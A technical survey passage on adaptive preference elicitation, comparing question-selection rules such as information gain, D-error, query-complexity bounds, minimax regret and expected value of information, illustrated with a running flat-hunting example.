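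Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a serious flaw in the volume removal rule in *Asking Easy Questions*. A question with two identical options gets the best possible score, because each answer has probability one half whatever the weights are, but the answer reveals nothing about the weights. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimisation usually stopped at other questions, which scored slightly lower but were more informative.

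They proposed maximising information gain instead. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The information gain of a question is

H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer under the current posterior. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, because the person might still choose either option. The best questions are easy for the person to answer, but their answers are hard to predict from the posterior.

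Suppose only two weight vectors are possible, the commuter's (0.83, 0.17, 0) and the quiet-lover's (0.14, 0.14, 0.72), and each has probability one half. Both people follow the logit model with β = 10.

| Flats in the question | Expected volume removed | Program's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical flats | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
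| (0.55, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.55) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Volume removal cannot tell the three questions apart. Information gain strongly favours the last, which both people can answer with confidence.

This advantage depends on the response model. Under a constant error rate of 10 percent, the person's uncertainty is 0.47 bits for every pair of distinct options, so maximising information gain selects the same questions as balancing the answers. The two rules differ only if errors become more common as the options get closer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their method is limited by the quality of its model of the person.

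In their simulations of four tasks, robots learned the weights faster from questions chosen by information gain than from those chosen by volume removal. They also tested both rules on people, 15 with simulated robots and 12 with a physical one. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two tasks where the researchers compared the resulting behaviour, participants preferred the behaviour learned from information-gain questions. The samples were small, but the results agree with the theory.

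Bıyık and colleagues also derived a stopping rule. Each question has a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when no question's information exceeds its penalty.

Robotics researchers have since extended information gain in several ways. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines it with demonstrations. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies it to reward functions represented by neural networks, which have far too many parameters for ordinary sampling.

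In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) criticise choosing questions by information gain because it rewards precise knowledge of every parameter, although many different parameters lead to the same behaviour. They choose questions that identify the reward function only as far as it affects something of interest, such as the ranking of behaviours. Their method outperformed information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

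### D-error and the ellipsoidal method

Market researchers usually measure uncertainty by D-error, the d-th root of the determinant of the posterior covariance matrix Σ. For a normal distribution, the square root of the determinant is proportional to the volume of a credible region, so a small D-error means the likely weights occupy a small region. D-error is closely related to information gain, because the entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of the determinant plus a constant.

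Minimising expected D-error by computing the posterior for every possible question and answer is far too slow with many attributes. The ellipsoidal method of Sauré and Vielma avoids this by representing current knowledge as a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, whose credible regions are ellipsoids around μ. After each answer, it replaces the exact posterior with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance (moment matching).

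**Updating.** Let a = A − B be the difference between the two options. Before the person answers, the utility difference a·w is normally distributed with mean and variance

m = a·μ and s² = aᵀΣa.

The answer depends on the weights only through this one number. It can therefore be written as m + sz, where z has a standard normal distribution. If the person chooses A, the density of z becomes proportional to

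φ(z) / (1 + exp(−m − sz)),

where φ is the standard normal density. The program finds the mean E and variance V of this distribution by numerical integration over the single variable z, however many attributes there are. The new mean and covariance of the weights are

μ + (E/s) Σa and Σ − ((1 − V)/s²)(Σa)(Σa)ᵀ.

In directions of weight space that are uncorrelated with a·w, nothing changes.

For the flat-hunter, suppose the prior mean is (4, 3, 3) and the weights are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 4. The first question compares commute with space, so a is (1, −1, 0), m is 1 and s² is 8. After a yes, E is 0.52 and V is 0.59. The mean moves to (4.74, 2.26, 3.00), and the variance of w1 − w2 falls from 8 to 4.7. The weight on quiet keeps its mean and variance. There is still a probability of about 13 percent that space counts more than commute, which the feasible-set method would have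 ruled out.

**Choosing the question.** An answer multiplies the determinant of the covariance matrix by V. Let p be the predicted probability that the person chooses A, and let V_A and V_B be the values of V after each answer. The expected D-error is then

det(Σ)^(1/d) · g(m, s), where g(m, s) = p·V_A^(1/d) + (1 − p)·V_B^(1/d).

Both p and the two variances depend only on m and s, so these two numbers determine how good the question is, however many attributes the options have.

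The function g yields the two rules of the polyhedral method. Choice balance follows because g is smallest when m is 0, which means that the cut passes through the centre of the ellipsoid. Post-choice symmetry follows because g also decreases as s grows. Among differences a of the same length, s is largest when a points along the longest axis of the ellipsoid, so that the cut runs across that axis.

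The two rules can conflict, because the available products may not allow a cut that satisfies both. Toubia and Hauser offered no exact way to weigh one against the other. The function g does so, and a closed-form approximation to the expected D-error makes the trade-off visible:

det(Σ)^(1/d) · [1 + s² / (2 + 2 cosh m)]^(−1/d).

The best question has the largest value of s²/(2 + 2 cosh m), where s² is the variance. The denominator is 4 at m = 0 and 5.09 at m = 1, so a question with m = 1 needs 27 percent more variance to be as good as a balanced one, with m = 0. A question with m = 2 needs 2.4 times the variance of a balanced one.

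The variance also depends on how much the options differ. If the flats in the first question were only half as far apart, the question would be better balanced, with m falling from 1 to 0.5, but s² would fall from 8 to 2. By the exact formula, the original question is expected to reduce D-error by 18 percent and the modified one by only 9 percent. As with information gain, a question whose options differ clearly is often better because people answer it more reliably.

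Response errors are also a new reason for post-choice symmetry. Without errors, any cut through the centre of a normal distribution would reduce the determinant of its covariance matrix by the same proportion. With errors, cutting across the longest axis is better because the differences in utility are larger. Sauré and Vielma illustrate this with an ellipse that has 100 times more variance along one axis than the other. Both cuts halve the ellipse, but a cut across the long axis leaves a credible region about 20 percent smaller than a cut across the short axis.

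To find the best question, the program computes g on a small grid of values for m and s and interpolates between them. It then searches for the best pair of products by mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over yes-or-no decisions. This is fast enough to run between questions. In the paper's simulations, the method outperformed three polyhedral methods on most measures.

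The normal approximation works worst when people rarely make mistakes, because the exact posterior then has sharp edges, like a feasible set, and an ellipsoid describes it poorly. Sauré and Vielma note that whether their method is suitable depends on the size of the noise in the answers relative to the spread of the prior.

A low D-error is also not always what the user needs. In *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013) aimed to rank options for a group of people. Their experiments with synthetic data suggested that minimising D-error may be a poor choice for this purpose. They proposed a criterion that focuses on the pair of options whose order is least certain.

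### Planning ahead and other recent designs

The selection rules above choose each question as if it were the last. This can be short-sighted, because a question's value may depend on which follow-up questions it makes useful. Planning a whole interview exactly is impractical because the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows too quickly.

Wang and colleagues plan ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. From the current posterior, their program simulates many continuations of the interview. It draws each simulated answer from its predicted probability, updates the posterior and records how much the variance has fallen. It runs more simulations from first questions that have led to large reductions, while still trying others. When its time is up, it asks the person the first question with the largest average reduction. It plans again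 after the person answers.

This requires many updates, so each one must take little computation. Wang and colleagues approximate the posterior with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It has only one parameter per weight and cannot represent arbitrary correlations between weights, so the program looks further ahead but uses a less accurate posterior. In computational tests on real and synthetic data, the method still reduced uncertainty more than the rules they compared it with.

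Other methods from 2026 look only one step ahead but focus on the final choice. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much a comparison is expected to improve the option finally chosen, which researchers had considered intractable to calculate. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) extends the formula to choose between asking an expert to compare two designs and testing one directly, based on which has the larger expected gain per unit of cost. When utility is a weighted sum of the measured outcomes, a comparison affects the calculation only through a single utility difference, as in the ellipsoidal method.

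*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) uses the posterior to decide when to stop. Comparing every pair among 15 alternatives would take 105 questions. The method re-ranks the alternatives after each answer, then asks about the highest-ranked pair the person has not yet compared. The posterior bounds the probability that the current favourite is the wrong choice, and the questions can end once that bound is low enough.

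## How many questions theory says are needed

People tire after a few dozen questions, so a method is practical only if it reaches a useful accuracy before then. Query complexity is the number of questions a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. It depends on the number of attributes, d, and on ε, the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and the true weight vector. Theorists usually report how the number grows with d and 1/ε and leave out constant factors. These can be large, so it also helps to work out one realistic case, with six attributes and an error of 0.05, the values Zilberstein and colleagues used in their heart-transplant study. Most of the proofs assume error-free answers.

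### A limit from counting

If each question has two possible answers, Q questions have 2^Q sequences of answers. Two people who give the same answers get the same questions and the same estimate, so the program can produce at most 2^Q different estimates. It is accurate for everyone only if every possible weight vector is within ε of at least one of these estimates.

The weights sum to 1, so they vary in d − 1 dimensions. Covering a line takes a number of estimates proportional to 1/ε, covering a flat area takes (1/ε)², and covering d − 1 dimensions takes (1/ε)^(d−1). Therefore

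2^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d−1), or Q ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε) + log₂ c,

where c depends only on d. Whatever the method, the number of questions grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). For d = 6 and ε = 0.05, the first term is 5 · log₂ 20, or about 22 questions. Halving the error adds five more.

The constant c lowers this figure. The region of possible weights has a five-dimensional volume of about 0.0204, and a ball with a radius of 0.05 has a volume of about 0.0000016, so covering the region takes at least 12,400 such balls. Since log₂ 12,400 is 13.6, every method needs at least 14 questions for some people. If the weight vectors have length 1 instead of summing to 1, the region is larger and the same calculation gives a minimum of 19 questions.

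Zilberstein and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for people who can also call two options equally good. They count 3^Q sequences of answers, because each of the Q questions can be answered in three ways. The third answer hardly reduces the number of questions, because an exact tie occurs only if the true weights lie on the cut, which has no volume. The calculation with balls therefore still gives 14.

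### Why a small volume is not enough

A method that halved the feasible set with every answer would come close to this limit. Cutting the set through its centre of gravity nearly achieves that. By Grünbaum's theorem, any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume (about 37 percent) on each side, so at most 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) remains after any answer. For a triangle, at most 5/9 of the area remains. With six attributes, 21 such cuts are enough to make the feasible set smaller in volume than a ball of radius 0.05.

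But a set with the same volume as a small ball can be too long to fit inside one. Suppose the program asks the flat-hunter only about the trade-off between space and quiet. It first asks whether w2 ≥ w3 (yes), then whether w2 ≥ 3w3 (no), then whether w2 ≥ (5/3)w3 (yes), and so on. Each cut runs through the corner (1, 0, 0) and the centre of gravity of the remaining region, and halves its area exactly. After ten questions, less than 0.1 percent of the triangle remains. The answers now show that space counts almost exactly twice as much as quiet, but the weight on commute could still be anything from 0 to 1. The feasible set is a sliver about 1.25 long, and more questions of this kind will not make it much shorter.

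With more attributes, the sliver becomes a thin slab. Cutting the slab parallel to its large faces halves its volume but barely changes its diameter, and only a cut across the slab reduces the diameter much.

*Multidimensional Binary Search for Contextual Decision-Making* (Lobel, Paes Leme and Vladu, 2016) studies this difficulty in a related problem called contextual search. For example, a seller might price a stream of different products whose values depend on the same hidden weights w. In each round the program receives a direction u, guesses the value of w·u, and learns only whether the guess was too high. A guess counts as a mistake if it is off by more than ε.

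The program cannot choose the directions, so an adversary can supply ones that waste its cuts. Lobel and colleagues prove that if the program's guesses always cut through the centre of gravity, its number of mistakes can grow with d², because the cuts remove volume mainly in directions where the set is already thin.

Lobel and colleagues' remedy, cylindrification, treats a direction as settled once the set's width in that direction falls below a small threshold. The program then enlarges the set so that it forms a box in the settled directions and keeps its projection onto the others, and cuts through the centre of gravity of the enlarged set. Lobel and colleagues measure progress by the volume of this projection. Each cut in a direction where the enlarged set is wider than ε reduces the volume by at least 1/e², about 14 percent. The number of mistakes then grows only as d log(d/ε).

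This result carries over to elicitation, where the program chooses the directions itself. Because the weights sum to 1, a comparison query can test whether w·u exceeds any chosen number. The proof limits the number of rounds in which the set is wider than ε in the direction of the question. A program that always asked about such a direction would therefore reduce the diameter to ε after on the order of d log(d/ε) questions. But the constants are large enough that the bound exceeds 1,000 questions for six attributes and an error of 0.05.

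### Why the standard methods have no advance bound

The polyhedral method of Toubia and Hauser and the analytic-centre method are both designed to cut the remaining region across its longest direction, which usually prevents slivers. Neither has an advance bound, meaning a proven limit on the number of questions that is known before the first question. Wei and colleagues give reasons for this for the polyhedral method, and another reason is that Grünbaum's theorem does not apply to the analytic centre.

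Sonnevend's ellipsoids guarantee that a cut through the analytic centre removes at least a tiny share of the volume. With six attributes, there are six constraints at the start, and the guaranteed share is about one part in 10,000. Each answer adds a constraint, and after 20 questions the guaranteed share is about one part in 20 million. Actual cuts usually remove far more, so the lack of a bound is not evidence that these methods need many questions.

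In ordinary convex optimisation, cutting-plane methods have bounds, known in advance, on the number of steps they need. The task is easier there because the program only needs to find some point in a target region whose volume has a known minimum, so tracking volume is enough. In elicitation the target is a single point, the true weights, so the program must shrink the feasible set in every direction.

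### Methods with an advance bound

The simplest way to control every direction is to search them one at a time. To find w1, the flat-hunter's weight on commute, a program could first offer flats with scores (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The flat-hunter prefers the first if w1 is at least 0.5. They do, so the program next tests 0.75, finds that w1 is lower, and tests 0.625. Each answer halves the possible range.

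Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm with a proof. The algorithm searches the region of possible weights along d − 1 perpendicular directions, stopping in each when the remaining range is at most 2ε/√(d − 1). The true weights then lie in a box whose centre is at most ε from any corner, and the algorithm returns that centre. It needs on the order of d log(d/ε) questions. With six attributes and an error of 0.05, the range in each direction starts at no more than 1.42 and must fall to 0.045. That takes five halvings in each of five directions, or 25 questions, which is not far above the minimum of 14.

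**Coordinate-wise cuts.** In the method of Wei and colleagues, each round of perpendicular cuts divides the smallest ball around the feasible set into 2^(d−1) equal pieces, and the person's answers select one. If the old ball has radius r, the smallest ball around one piece has radius

r · √(1 − 1/(d − 1)).

With three attributes, the ball is a disc, and each round of two questions reduces the radius by 29 percent. With six attributes, a round of five questions reduces it by only 11 percent, because each piece has 1/32 of the ball's volume but still contains points that are far apart.

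Repeating this step gives a bound of order d² log(1/ε), which comes to 33 rounds, or 165 questions, for six attributes and an error of 0.05. The bound is conservative because the proof replaces each remaining piece with a full ball before the next round. This adds back most of the volume the cuts removed, so the new ball has 57 percent of the old one's volume. Lobel and colleagues describe the same loss in an earlier method, which replaces each half-ellipsoid with a full ellipsoid and so needs about d steps to remove a constant share of the volume.

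**Iterative sieving**, the method in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025), eliminates options instead of cutting the space of weights. Its original purpose was to find the best item on a list using only comparisons. If each item has n yes-or-no features, the number of comparisons grows as n², up to logarithmic factors, however long the list is.

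Zilberstein and colleagues use the method to learn weights. Among all options whose score vectors have length 1, a person's favourite is the one whose scores are proportional to their weights. For the flat-hunter, that option is (0.85, 0.47, 0.23). Finding the favourite on a sufficiently dense list of such options therefore reveals the weights to within ε. With six attributes and an error of 0.05, the list has millions of entries.

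In each round, the program draws a random sample from the list and asks comparison queries until it has ranked the whole sample. It then uses the ranking to rule out other options without asking about them. Suppose the flat-hunter ranks three flats in this order: (0.8, 0.5, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5, 0.6). The first preference implies that 0.2w1 − 0.2w2 ≥ 0, and the second that 0.2w2 − 0.3w3 ≥ 0. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives

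0.2w1 + 0.2w2 − 0.6w3 ≥ 0.

So a flat with scores (0.6, 0.3, 0.9) cannot be better than the top-ranked one, even though it is much quieter, and the program can discard it.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that a large enough sample eliminates at least half the list in expectation. The sample size depends on the conic dimension, their term for the length of the longest sequence of options in which no option's comparison with the first follows from the ranking of the options before it. For approximate answers, the conic dimension grows roughly as d log(1/ε), with an extra log d when there are many attributes.

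Sorting k options takes about k log k questions, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, which, like k, is of order d log(1/ε). Multiplying the questions per round by the number of rounds gives the bound of Zilberstein and colleagues, which is of order d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε)). This bounds the expected number of questions for every person, because the average is taken only over the program's own random samples.

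Following the theory exactly would take too many questions to be practical. For six attributes and an error of 0.05, the theory requires samples of about 240 options. Ranking one sample takes roughly 1,600 questions, and about 13 rounds bring the total to around 20,000. Zilberstein and colleagues used samples of about 20 options. The eliminations are still valid with smaller samples, but the proof no longer guarantees that each round halves the list.

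The hybrid method of Zilberstein and colleagues makes analytic-centre cuts before sieving. The cuts also save questions, because they let the program discard every option that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights in the feasible set. In later rounds the program repeats this test with the constraints from the ranked sample added. These eliminations require no questions and never remove a better option, so the bound for the hybrid is the bound for sieving plus the 30 questions allowed for the cuts. Participants in the study needed about 40 questions on average.

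The table lists the bounds for error-free answers, starting with the minimum for any method.

| Method | Growth in the number of questions | Six attributes, error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any method | d log(1/ε) | 14 |
| Attribute-by-attribute binary search | d log(d/ε) | 25 |
| Coordinate-wise polyhedral method | d² log(1/ε) | 165 |
| Centre-of-gravity cuts with cylindrification | d log(d/ε) | more than 1,000 |
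| Iterative sieving | d² log²(1/ε), times a log factor | about 20,000 |
| Standard polyhedral and analytic-centre methods | no known bound | no known bound |

At this problem size, the order of growth is a poor guide to the number of questions needed. Cylindrification has the same order as attribute-by-attribute search, but its bound is more than 40 times as high. The coordinate-wise method's bound is smaller than cylindrification's, even though it grows with d². Only the bound of 25 is a number of questions most people would tolerate.

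All these methods require that the options shown can be designed freely. Ge and colleagues prove that if someone else chooses the pairs, even an unlimited number of error-free answers may not be enough, because none of the pairs may involve a trade-off. A company that can offer only existing products has some choice of pairs, but its products may not allow the cuts that a proof requires.

### Averages over a prior

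With a uniform prior, the counting limit also applies to the average number of questions a Bayesian method needs. All the weight vectors that lead to the same sequence of answers must fit inside a ball of radius ε, so with six attributes each sequence has a probability of at most 1 in 12,400. Each yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so identifying the sequence takes at least 13.6 questions on average.

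An informative prior can lower the average number of questions. If earlier respondents show that people's weights occupy only half the original range in each of the five directions, the volume to search is 32 times smaller and the minimum number of questions falls by five. The earlier population prior gave one order of importance a probability of 60 percent and the other five 8 percent each. Under that prior, identifying a person's order takes at least 1.9 bits on average, compared with 2.6 if all six orders are equally likely.

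The saving depends on the prior being right, and not everyone benefits from it. With ideal questions, a program needs about log₂(1/p) questions to identify an order with prior probability p, ignoring rounding to whole questions. That is 0.7 for the common order and 3.6 for each of the others. If all six orders were in fact equally common, the average would be 3.2, more than with no prior information.

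These figures assume that ideal questions exist and that the program finds them. Most theory about actual Bayesian questioning concerns a greedy rule called generalised binary search. The program starts with a finite list of candidate weight vectors, each with a prior probability. It then applies choice balance to the list by always asking the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly.

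Limiting the possible weights to a finite list of candidates prevents questions from cutting the remaining region into ever thinner slivers. If the candidates lie about ε apart, a region thinner than ε is only one candidate wide and cannot be split lengthwise again. However, the true weights usually fall between candidates, so even a correct answer may rule out the candidate nearest to them.

Greedy questioning may need N − 1 questions to identify one of N candidates if every available question rules out only one. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives geometric conditions under which the greedy rule needs at most a constant times log N questions. This bound holds for every candidate, whatever its prior probability. For a list that covers the possible weights with a spacing of ε, log N is of order d log(1/ε), the same order as the lower bound.

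Other results need no such conditions but apply only to the average over the prior. Sanjoy Dasgupta proved an early one in 2004. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) gives the strongest bound known at the time:

average questions, greedy rule ≤ (ln(1/p_min) + 1) · average questions, best possible plan,

where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. The argument rests on adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns that *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) develops as a general theory. A measure of progress has this property if the expected benefit of asking a given question never rises as more answers come in. The greedy rule then loses little by not planning ahead.

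The guarantee is still loose. With 12,400 equally likely candidates, the factor is 10.4, so if the best plan averaged 14 questions, the greedy rule could average as many as 146. If the least likely candidate had a probability of one in a million, the factor would be 14.8. A person whose weights have low prior probability may also need many more questions than the average, and this type of bound doesn't limit the number for that person.

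### The limit when people make errors

Errors reduce the information in each answer. With a constant error rate of 10 percent, each answer gives at most 0.53 bits about the weights, because the person's own uncertainty accounts for the other 0.47 bits. Dividing by 0.53 raises the rough count of 22 questions to about 41 and the more exact minimum of 14 to about 26. The count of 22 rises to about 78 with an error rate of 20 percent and to about 180 with 30 percent.

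This limit applies to both families of methods. No number of answers gives certainty when people make errors, so the figures are rough minimums for reaching the stated accuracy with high probability. They assume a known error rate and independent errors. Someone who has misunderstood an attribute will make the same mistake each time, and more questions will not correct it.

A cutting-plane method could guard against errors by repeating each question and accepting the majority answer. With an error rate of 10 percent, asking each of the binary search's 25 questions nine times gives about a 98 percent chance that all 25 majority answers are correct. But this takes 225 questions, far more than the minimum. A Bayesian method can get closer to the minimum because its posterior combines the evidence from different questions instead of settling each one separately. Nowak also describes a version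 of the greedy rule that tolerates errors and still needs a number of questions that grows only as log N.

Assuming a constant error rate is optimistic here, because an accurate estimate requires cuts close to the true weights, where answers are almost random under the logit model. Ge and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. Their program repeats each question and, if the answers are split too evenly, treats the true weights as lying near that cut. The number of repetitions grows as 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the probability of a correct answer when the true weights are ε/√(d − 1) away from the cut.

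For the logit model with β = 10, six attributes, an error of 0.05 and options that differ by a length of 1, p₀ is only 0.556. The proof then requires about 8,000 repetitions of each question to succeed with 95 percent probability, or 200,000 questions in total. A method that used the answers efficiently would need about 400. By a standard large-sample approximation, n answers about one direction leave a standard deviation of about 0.2/√n in that direction, so 80 answers in each of the five directions would bring the typical error down to 0.05. Halving that error would take four times as many questions under the logit model, but only about nine more at the information limit for a constant 10 percent error rate.

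## Learning the weights or making a good choice

The bounds in the previous section apply to finding the weights. A person who only wants to choose a flat can often stop answering questions much earlier. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani's *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* describes a buyer who wants a "safe" car but has a personal definition of "safe". If that definition requires side airbags, and no car in the buyer's price range has them, the rest of the definition cannot affect the purchase.

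Both cutting-plane and Bayesian methods have a version that aims to make a good choice. The cutting-plane version limits the worst-case loss from its recommendation over the feasible set of weights. The Bayesian version recommends the option with the highest expected utility under the posterior. The two versions can recommend different options after the same answers.

### Maximum regret

The flat-hunter's two answers showed that w1 ≥ w2 and w2 ≥ w3. Suppose two flats are available, this time scored from 0 to 10. Flat P = (10, 0, 2) has the shortest commute on the market but very little space. Flat Q = (7, 7, 3) has a fairly short commute and a good amount of space.

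The pairwise maximum regret of recommending x when y was available is the largest possible advantage of y:

R(x, y) = max over w in the feasible set of w·(y − x).

The maximum regret of x is the largest value of R(x, y) over all available options y, which is the most utility the user could lose by choosing x. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, and that smallest value is called the minimax regret.

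For a fixed list of options, Wang and Boutilier compute these numbers by linear programming. If the person chose Aₖ over Bₖ in question k, the program for R(x, y) is

maximise w·(y − x)
subject to w·(Aₖ − Bₖ) ≥ 0 for every k, w1 + … + wd = 1 and all wᵢ ≥ 0.

Each ordered pair of options needs its own linear program, so a list of n options needs n(n − 1).

For P against Q, the program maximises −3w1 + 7w2 + w3 subject to w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3. The solution is the corner (1/2, 1/2, 0), where Q is worth 7 and P is worth 5, so the maximum regret of P is 2. For Q against P, the solution is (1, 0, 0), where P is worth 10 and Q is worth 7, so the maximum regret of Q is 3. P is therefore the minimax-regret choice because its maximum regret is lower.

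Q has the higher expected utility. Because utility is linear in the weights, an option's average utility equals its utility at the average weights. With a uniform distribution on the feasible set, the average weights are (0.61, 0.28, 0.11), which give utilities of 6.33 for P and 6.56 for Q. Q is also better at the flat-hunter's true weights, by 6.4 to 5.8.

The two criteria can select different options even when they use the same answers and nobody has made a mistake, because one uses the worst case and the other the average. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) points out that minimising expected regret always selects the same option as maximising expected utility. Here the expected regret is 0.61 for P and 0.39 for Q.

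The example is not evidence that expected utility generally chooses better. Q is the better flat on 61 percent of the feasible set, and this flat-hunter's weights are in that part. A person with weights (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) would have given the same two answers and would lose 1.3 by taking Q. The average also depends on the prior. If most people who give these answers cared overwhelmingly about their commute, choosing by expected utility would also give P.

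Another awkward property of minimax regret, which Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge, is that adding an option to the list can change the choice between the others. Suppose a third flat comes on the market, R = (2, 10, 10), which is spacious and silent but far from work.

| Recommended flat | Regret against P | Regret against Q | Regret against R | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
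| Q | 3.00 | – | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| R | 8.00 | 5.00 | – | 8.00 |

The minimax-regret choice is now Q instead of P, although neither flat has changed and R has by far the largest maximum regret. R's average utility is only 5.11, so Q still has the highest expected utility.

### The current-solution strategy

If the minimax regret is too high, the program needs to ask more questions. The current-solution strategy of Boutilier and colleagues takes the option the program would recommend now and finds the alternative that could beat it by the most. The version for comparison queries then asks the person to choose between the two. If they prefer the current recommendation, its regret against that alternative falls to zero. If they prefer the alternative, minimax regret may stay the same, but the answer usually removes a large part of the feasible set.

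With all three flats available, the program would recommend Q, whose maximum regret is 3, against P. It therefore asks the flat-hunter to choose between P and Q. They choose Q, which lowers Q's maximum regret to 1.67, now against R. The program then asks them to choose between Q and R, and they choose Q again. Q is the best flat under every remaining weight vector, so minimax regret is zero and the program can stop asking questions.

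The weights are still known only roughly. The weight on commute could be anything from 0.44 to 0.70, the weight on space from 0.21 to 0.50, and the weight on quiet from 0 to 0.25. Narrowing these ranges would not change the recommendation.

Boutilier and colleagues tested a version of the strategy on two large simulated problems. Their simulated users said whether the utility of a feature, or combination of features, was above a given value, rather than comparing whole options. The program asked about whichever feature of the current recommendation or its strongest rival had the least certain utility.

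The first problem was renting a car, with 26 attributes and about 62 billion configurations. Minimax regret started at about 18 percent of the best achievable utility, then fell below 2 percent after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. The second problem was buying a house, with 20 attributes and about 48 million configurations. Minimax regret fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions. These are averages over 45 runs with error-free answers.

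These numbers are too high for most shoppers, but the models were also much larger than a simple weighted sum. The house problem had 160 unknown utilities, many of them for combinations of attributes, such as a large yard with a fence and a pool. The researchers suggest that 160 questions would be reasonable only for high-stakes decisions. They expected the comparison version to work well too, but did not test it.

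They also tested a strategy that always halves the widest remaining range, whether or not any available product depends on it. It reduced regret much more slowly on the car problem, and they conclude that polyhedral methods alone would not work well for such problems. This is only indirect evidence, because the strategy they tested handles each unknown separately, while Toubia and Hauser's polyhedral method cuts across several weights at once. But in both methods, the cuts don't take into account which products are available.

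A seemingly more rigorous alternative is to pick the question that guarantees the largest fall in minimax regret, whatever the person answers. Wang and Boutilier found that this rule can stall because every available question may have one answer that brings no immediate improvement. The rule then scores every question at zero, even if the other answer would help greatly. They instead weight the improvement from each answer by that answer's probability. This works better but requires assuming how likely each answer is, which feasible-set methods otherwise avoid.

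Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, use a different test for when the program can make a recommendation. An option is possibly optimal if it is the best on the list under at least one weight vector still under consideration. The person's favourite must be possibly optimal, so the program can discard every option that isn't and, once only one option is left, recommend it.

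This test can rule out the option that minimax regret recommends. Viappiani and Boutilier give an example with two attributes and five options, in which the option with the lowest maximum regret is not the best under any weights. It is a compromise with a maximum regret of 0.5, compared with at least 0.55 for each of the others. A person who must decide immediately might reasonably accept it, but answering another question can lead to a better choice.

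### Expected value of information

Bayesian methods can judge a question by how much it should improve the final choice. The expected value of information of a question q is

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) · max E[u(x) | r] − max E[u(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers r and each maximum runs over the available options x. The first term is the expected utility of the best recommendation after the answer. The second is the expected utility of the best recommendation now.

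Suppose the program asks "P or Q?" when all three flats are available, the distribution on the feasible set is uniform and the answer is error-free. The cut 3w1 = 7w2 + w3 divides the set into a part with 39 percent of the area, where P is better, and a part with 61 percent, where Q is better. Since utility is linear, the program needs only the average weights in each part.

| Answer | Probability | Average weights | Utility of P | Utility of Q | Utility of R |
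|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | (0.61, 0.28, 0.11) | 6.33 | 6.56 | 5.11 |
| P | 0.39 | (0.76, 0.17, 0.07) | 7.71 | 6.71 | 3.94 |
| Q | 0.61 | (0.52, 0.34, 0.14) | 5.47 | 6.46 | 5.84 |

The program would recommend Q without asking the question, for an expected utility of 6.56. If it asks, it recommends whichever flat the person chooses, which raises the expected utility to 0.386 × 7.71 + 0.614 × 6.46 = 6.94. The question is therefore worth about 0.39. The program should not ask it if the time and effort of answering would lower the person's utility by more than that.

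The question is worth less if the person might answer it wrongly. Its value would fall to 0.29 at an error rate of 10 percent, and to zero at 39 percent or more, because the program would then recommend Q whatever the answer.

A question can provide a lot of information about the weights without improving the decision. Suppose the program asks the user to compare two hypothetical flats with scores (5, 4, 0) and (5, 0, 10), which tests whether w2 ≥ 2.5w3. This cut halves the feasible set exactly, so an error-free answer provides one bit of information, compared with 0.96 bits for the question about P and Q. But Q has the highest average utility after either answer to the hypothetical question, so that question's expected value of information is zero, and a program that selects questions by information gain would still choose it over the one about P and Q.

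Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, criticise information gain for the same reason. They compute the expected value of information from a sample of weight vectors drawn from the posterior. For each possible answer, the program

- gives each sampled vector a weight equal to the probability that a person with those preferences would give that answer,
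- adds up the weighted vectors and divides by the sample size, and
- finds the available option with the highest utility at the resulting vector.

The first term of the formula is the sum of these highest utilities over all the answers. They already include the probabilities of the answers, so they need no further weighting. The same procedure works for any response model.

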